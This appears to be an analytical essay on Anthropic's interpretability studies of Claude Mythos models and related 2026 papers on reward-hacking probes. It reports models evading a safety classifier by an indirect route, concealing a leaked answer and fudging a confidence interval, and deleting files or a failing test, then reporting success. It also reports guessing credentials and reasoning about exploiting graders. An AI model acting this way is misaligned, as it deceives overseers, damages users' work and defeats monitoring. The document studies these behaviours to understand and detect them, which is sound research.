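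Anthropic found a "persist after failure" feature that fired after each error. Features for "fallback method" and "changing approach" fired alongside it until the last and most intrusive attempt. A feature that responds to words like "jackpot" grew stronger as the model made partial progress. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the same time. The researchers speculate that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

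These features are good candidates for a study of persistence, but there is little evidence yet that they cause it. A feature that fires after every error may just represent the error. To rule this out, one would compare its activation after failures where the agent tried again with its activation after failures where it stopped. The card reports no steering results for the three features and does not compare their activation before and after RL. Still, having separate features for persisting and for changing approach is encouraging, because a simple count of attempts does not distinguish the two.

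Anthropic also studied what makes Mythos 5 stop working, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation vector into a short description, as the activation verbalizer for Mythos Preview did. In one session, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base, but the model made one tool call and said there was nothing to find. The NLA's descriptions of its final message mentioned a token budget about to run out, although 2.43 million tokens remained. In a long performance-tuning session, the descriptions mentioned tiredness each time the model decided to wind down.

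The researchers don't treat such descriptions as a reliable record of the model's reasoning. But the descriptions suggest that RL could make an agent continue for longer by weakening whatever represents "time to stop", rather than by strengthening a direction for persistence. In that case, a search for a strengthened direction would find nothing.

### Recognizing a transgression

In many of the transgressions Anthropic examined, features related to rule-breaking or danger were active while the model acted. For instance, when a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting, a "policy violation" feature fired and the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, but it then planned an indirect way to get the same result. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither. The activation verbalizer, however, described the plan as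 a legitimate way to meet the request. The researchers conclude that the features tracked circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

A case involving a leaked answer shows the contrast between accident and misconduct better, because both happened in the same transcript. The developers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the query, which suggests a real accident. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. The model then submitted the leaked number, did not disclose the leak, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion fired during that last step.

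The session's general topic and style hardly changed during this sequence, so the features are less likely to have been responding to either. Some may still have been responding to words, because the model reasoned openly about how suspicious its interval would look. The team found this kind of cover-up in only a few transcripts, all from earlier versions.

### Steering just before a destructive action

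For a causal test, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which the model had, without permission, done something irreversible or hard to reverse, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut each transcript just before the action and sampled new continuations from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which the problem was more pronounced. The model was generally less likely to do damage if it first wrote out its reasoning.

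They then steered the model with a large set of candidate directions. These included SAE features, "emotion vectors" derived from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and "persona vectors" derived from prompts that give the model a personality. Three groups had reliable effects. The last column of the table shows how active each group was in unsteered transcripts just before a destructive action, compared with similar transcripts in which the model stopped to reason:

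| Directions | Effect on reasoning first | Effect on destructive actions | Activity before real destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Rigour (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer | Lower |

Anthropic did not expect calm to make the model more destructive. Its explanation is that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it pause and reason first, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate.

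The evidence here is fairly strong, since the steering results and the unsteered activations agree. The card doesn't mention steering with random directions in this experiment, but general disruption would be unlikely to give the two kinds of emotion opposite effects. It is less certain that steering changes the model's actions by changing how much it reasons, since a direction could affect both independently. Steering the model while preventing it from reasoning would show how much of the effect remains.

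The researchers saw representations of desperation grow more active as the model repeatedly failed a test, then drop when it hacked the test. High negative emotion therefore preceded some reward hacks, whereas low negative emotion preceded destructive actions. A study that grouped both as "misaligned behaviour" might find no relationship with emotion.

The team also ran the pretrained base model and Mythos Preview on the same text. The emotion vectors were about equally active in both, but the rigour vectors were more active in Mythos Preview. Steering toward the rigour vectors reduced destructive actions, and these actions became somewhat less common over post-training. This is as close as the study gets to a complete attribution, but there is no estimate of how much of the decline the increase in rigour explains. Inhibiting the rigour vectors in the final model until they match their level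 in the base model would provide one.

### How amplifying "unsafe code" made the agent safer

When Anthropic strongly amplified the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the credentials session, the model searched for credentials much less, although one would expect a feature that fires during a transgression to encourage it. The model often described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Inhibiting the feature also reduced the search, but without refusals. The model didn't consider the intrusive approach and worked on the task by ordinary means.

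In some other transcripts, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. The researchers propose that such features represent both the content of an unsafe action and the fact that it is bad. A little amplification makes the idea more prominent, and the model may act on it, while a lot triggers a refusal.

A simple product illustrates this. Let p be the probability that the model comes up with the action and q the probability that it refuses once it has. It then carries out the action with probability p(1 − q). With invented numbers:

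| Steering | p | q | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Moderately amplified | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Strongly amplified | 80% | 80% | 16% |

Both probabilities rise steadily with the strength of steering, but the rate of the action rises and then falls.

The dual role complicates the usual two-sided steering test. Strong amplification alone would suggest that the "unsafe code" feature prevents credential searches, while inhibition alone would suggest that it promotes them. Testing several strengths and counting refusals separately avoids both mistakes. The dual role also complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because if RL makes such a feature more active, transgressions could become more or less common depending on how active the feature already was.

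As further support, the team compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The highest similarities were only about 0.13, so the feature overlaps with these emotions but isn't the same as any of them. For comparison, two random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

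### The same transcripts, before and after post-training

Anthropic tested whether post-training had made these behaviours more likely, or whether the pretrained model was already likely to misbehave when continuing a transcript of an agent at work. The researchers took transcripts in which post-trained models took various kinds of misaligned action and cut each one just before the action. They then sampled continuations from both the pretrained model and the final post-trained model, and graded each one for that behaviour.

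| Behaviour | Change from pretrained to post-trained |
|---|---|
| Task cheating (reward hacking) | Among the largest increases |
| Overeagerness (doing more than the user asked) | Among the largest increases |
| Deception and concealment | Modest decrease |
| Destructive actions | Modest decrease |

The pretrained model already showed many of these behaviours, so post-training doesn't fully explain them. But post-training seems to have made the model more likely to complete tasks by any available means, and slightly less likely to lie or cause damage. This is roughly what one would expect if developers reward completed tasks and penalize obvious harm.

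The increases are less certain than the decreases, because every transcript was one in which a post-trained model had misbehaved. Suppose two kinds of situation, A and B, are equally common. The post-trained model cheats in 10% of A and 2% of B, while the pretrained model cheats in 2% of A and 10% of B, so both cheat 6% of the time overall. But transcripts in which the post-trained model cheated will include five from A for every one from B. When both models are resampled on those transcripts, the post-trained model's rate is (5 × 10% + 2%) / 6, or 8.7%, and the pretrained model's is 3.3%. Post-training would appear to have more than doubled cheating, even though the overall rate was unchanged.

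This selection biases the comparison against finding a decrease, so the drop in deception and destructive actions is more credible than the rise in cheating. The bias may be small if most of the transcripts came from early snapshots that differed a lot from the final model, but in that case part of the decrease may reflect improvements late in training.

The comparison is also difficult because a pretrained model isn't an agent. It continues whatever text it receives, and if the transcript already contains hints of misconduct, the most likely continuation may be more misconduct. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a pretrained model's natural behaviour in a long coding session is hard to define. A checkpoint from just before RL would be a better starting point because it can already use tools and follow instructions. It would also separate the effects of RL from those of the rest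 of post-training, which this comparison cannot do.

### Why the attribution failed

Anthropic then tried to explain these changes in behaviour by changes in particular features, mostly without success. A feature's causal effect, as measured by steering, often changed during post-training. There was also no clear correlation between how much a feature affected behaviour and how much its activation had shifted. In some cases, the researchers learned more by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour. These searches found data that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

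A small calculation shows why a changing effect is such a problem. Suppose a feature with activation a raises the rate of some behaviour by c percentage points per unit, so that its contribution is ca. From the earlier checkpoint (E) to the later one (L), the contribution changes by

c_L a_L − c_E a_E = c_E (a_L − a_E) + (c_L − c_E) a_L

If a feature's activation falls slightly, from 3.0 to 2.8, while its effect rises from 2 to 5 points per unit, its contribution grows from 6 to 14 points. The fall in activation accounts for −0.4 points of the change and the stronger effect for +8.4. A search for features whose activation rose would miss this one. The direction for evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 showed a similar pattern during RL: it barely moved, but steering along it had a growing effect. The dual role also means that c isn't constant even within one checkpoint.

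This negative result could reflect a limitation of sparse autoencoders, a flaw in the comparison, or a mistake in the idea that traits can be traced to directions.

The dictionary was clearly part of the problem. Like the one for Sonnet 4.5, it came from a single snapshot, so using it on other checkpoints carries the same risks. It also missed at least one concept that other methods detected, reasoning about graders. A crosscoder trained on both checkpoints and on agent transcripts would be a fairer test.

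The comparison was also very demanding, because almost everything about a model's responses changes between the pretrained model and the finished assistant, and features may well have different effects in the two models. Changes over a few hundred steps of RL should be smaller and easier to follow. The missing correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears. Training need not shift every feature that can affect a behaviour, so many features with large effects should stay unchanged even if a few others explain the change in behaviour.

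The success of the text searches is the best evidence against the idea. It suggests that some "overeagerness" is a collection of separate habits, each learned in particular training environments, with no general disposition behind them. But text searches can only find habits that involve distinctive words, so their success doesn't show how common such habits are. RL training data also consist largely of the model's own attempts, so a command may be frequent there because the model already favoured it. Only the rewards can show whether training reinforced it.

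If overeagerness is a collection of habits, removing the environments that reinforced one habit should leave the others intact, but if it is a general disposition, the others should weaken too.

Anthropic came close to such an experiment while training Claude Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks began at a login screen but provided no credentials, so RL inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing them. The team built new environments without this flaw in training, and the model tried to guess credentials in every attempt there. In about 20% of attempts, it did something more serious. On a separate set of unfamiliar computer-use tasks, it hacked the reward about 15% of the time.

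The company's conclusion that the habit generalized widely is plausible, but every other production Claude model also guessed credentials 100% of the time, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of this training run. A later audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible, and the company has temporarily removed them from future runs. A model trained without those environments would be a good test of the two predictions, especially if researchers also compared its activations with those of Mythos 5.1.

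Directly rewarded cheating is much rarer than attempts to cheat. In one large family of coding environments, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 obtained answers improperly and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. But in the environments shared by the most recent models, Anthropic flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. One possible reason attempts persist is that some training methods, such as GRPO, give every step in an episode equal credit. If an agent looks for a leaked answer, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly, such training reinforces the search as well.

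### Reasoning about graders

In a few training episodes, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's activations of reasoning about how its work would be scored, even though its text contained no such reasoning. In one episode, the model used a method that its instructions prohibited and added a false statement to its code that it had not. The activation verbalizer described this as a signal to potential checkers.

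In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A feature for knowingly breaking rules was also active. The researchers found no feature for graders, and suspect their dictionary was too small to include one. They did not test whether the reasoning about graders influenced what the model did.

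Anthropic measured this more systematically for Mythos 5, although on a version that differed from the final model in important ways. For each coding episode, the researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens the model had written. A language model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and whether that awareness was nominal (noting that a grader exists) or exploitative (considering how to satisfy it). If 10% of an episode's tokens carry such a signal, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is about 40%, so the method can miss short stretches of this reasoning.

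Awareness was concentrated in environments the company had classified as high-risk for "grader hacking", where the model can exploit the language model that scores its work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that read the values off the card's charts, about 24% of episodes in these environments showed unverbalized awareness, including 6% with exploitative awareness. In real use, the figure was about 3%. Awareness rose during training, as did the number of flags from a separate monitor that reads only the model's reasoning. Exploitative awareness rose less than nominal awareness.

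Directions built from pairs of prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code:" with and without a mention of grading, supported the NLA's results. They were more active in the high-risk environments and, within those, in the episodes that the NLA had identified. Sparse autoencoders again failed to measure the concept. The researchers think the concept may be too complex for a single feature, or that their method of interpreting features may have missed it. Other directions did measure it, so for this concept, at least, the problem is in the autoencoders' dictionary of features.

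The team then inhibited three of these directions in a sample of high-risk environments. The model became less likely to describe minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or say that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, and it fell most when the team inhibited the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting a language-model judge. The content of the model's solutions appeared mostly unaffected, though the researchers did not measure this.

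This is better evidence than the earlier work provided for any single feature, because the representation grew during training, was more active where graders were easier to exploit, and affected behaviour that earned reward. But that behaviour is a style of writing, not exploitation of the environment. The researchers did not test whether steering toward grader awareness would make the model cheat more, and they did not add the direction to an earlier checkpoint. Other factors also affect these habits, since making the training prompts look more like real use reduced them while awareness declined only modestly.

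For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted awareness of grading only when the model put it into words and the prompt didn't mention a grader. The model already referred to grading in more than half of the longer agentic coding episodes at the start of RL, and the rate stayed roughly constant after that. In environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

These results don't contradict the rise in Mythos 5, because they come from a different model and mostly a different measure. How each analysis handled episode length may also matter. Longer episodes contained much more talk of graders, and episode lengths changed during RL, so the researchers analysed long and short episodes separately. The published analysis of Mythos 5 doesn't describe separating episodes by length. Its NLA measure used a fixed number of tokens, which removes the most obvious effect of length,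 but longer tasks could still give the model more reason to think about grading.

A model can be aware of a grader and still behave well. In an audit of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had come to depend on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to talk to other people, while the NLA repeatedly described the conversation as a scored exercise. A monitor that treated every sign of grader awareness as an attempt to exploit the environment would have raised a false alarm.

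### Probes for reward hacking in open models

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, examines activations during reward hacking in much smaller models. The researchers used Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on examples of reward hacking, another on ordinary instructions, and the rest on mixtures of the two. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and a linear classifier on the resulting features.

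The classifier agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses. For the versions trained only on hacks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Falcon and 0.96 for Llama. It also worked on mixtures not in its training data. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and toward the end of Qwen's, so reading every model at one fixed position could make one look more prone to hacking just because of the timing.

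The classifier learned to distinguish the hack-trained version from the ordinary one while each processed text it had generated, so it could have learned any difference between them, including the style of their training data. The models also learned from fixed examples of hacks, whereas an agent in RL discovers hacks by acting.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) partly avoids both problems. The researchers trained probes on responses from a base model and three separate RL runs that had developed reward hacking, using the environment's own checks to identify the hacks. For the coding task, the data came from 704 held-out problems, with five attempts per problem from each RL run. Using three runs makes a probe less likely to depend on the quirks of one. If nearly all the hacks came from the RL models, though, a probe could still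 partly detect which model had produced the text. Testing it only on responses from a single checkpoint would rule this out. Unlike Anthropic, these researchers used the coding probe during training, so it had to stay accurate as the model adapted to it.

A model may also recognize a hack equally well before and after it learns to use one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested this with six multiple-choice questions about exploits in coding tasks, sampling 48 answers to each. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B identified the exploits as reward hacks both before and after RL. The paper concludes that the trained model understands what its exploits are and rationalizes them. If the model's internal representations of hacks are also unchanged, a direction for "this is a hack" might be equally active in both checkpoints on the same text, even though only the trained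 checkpoint goes on to use the hack.
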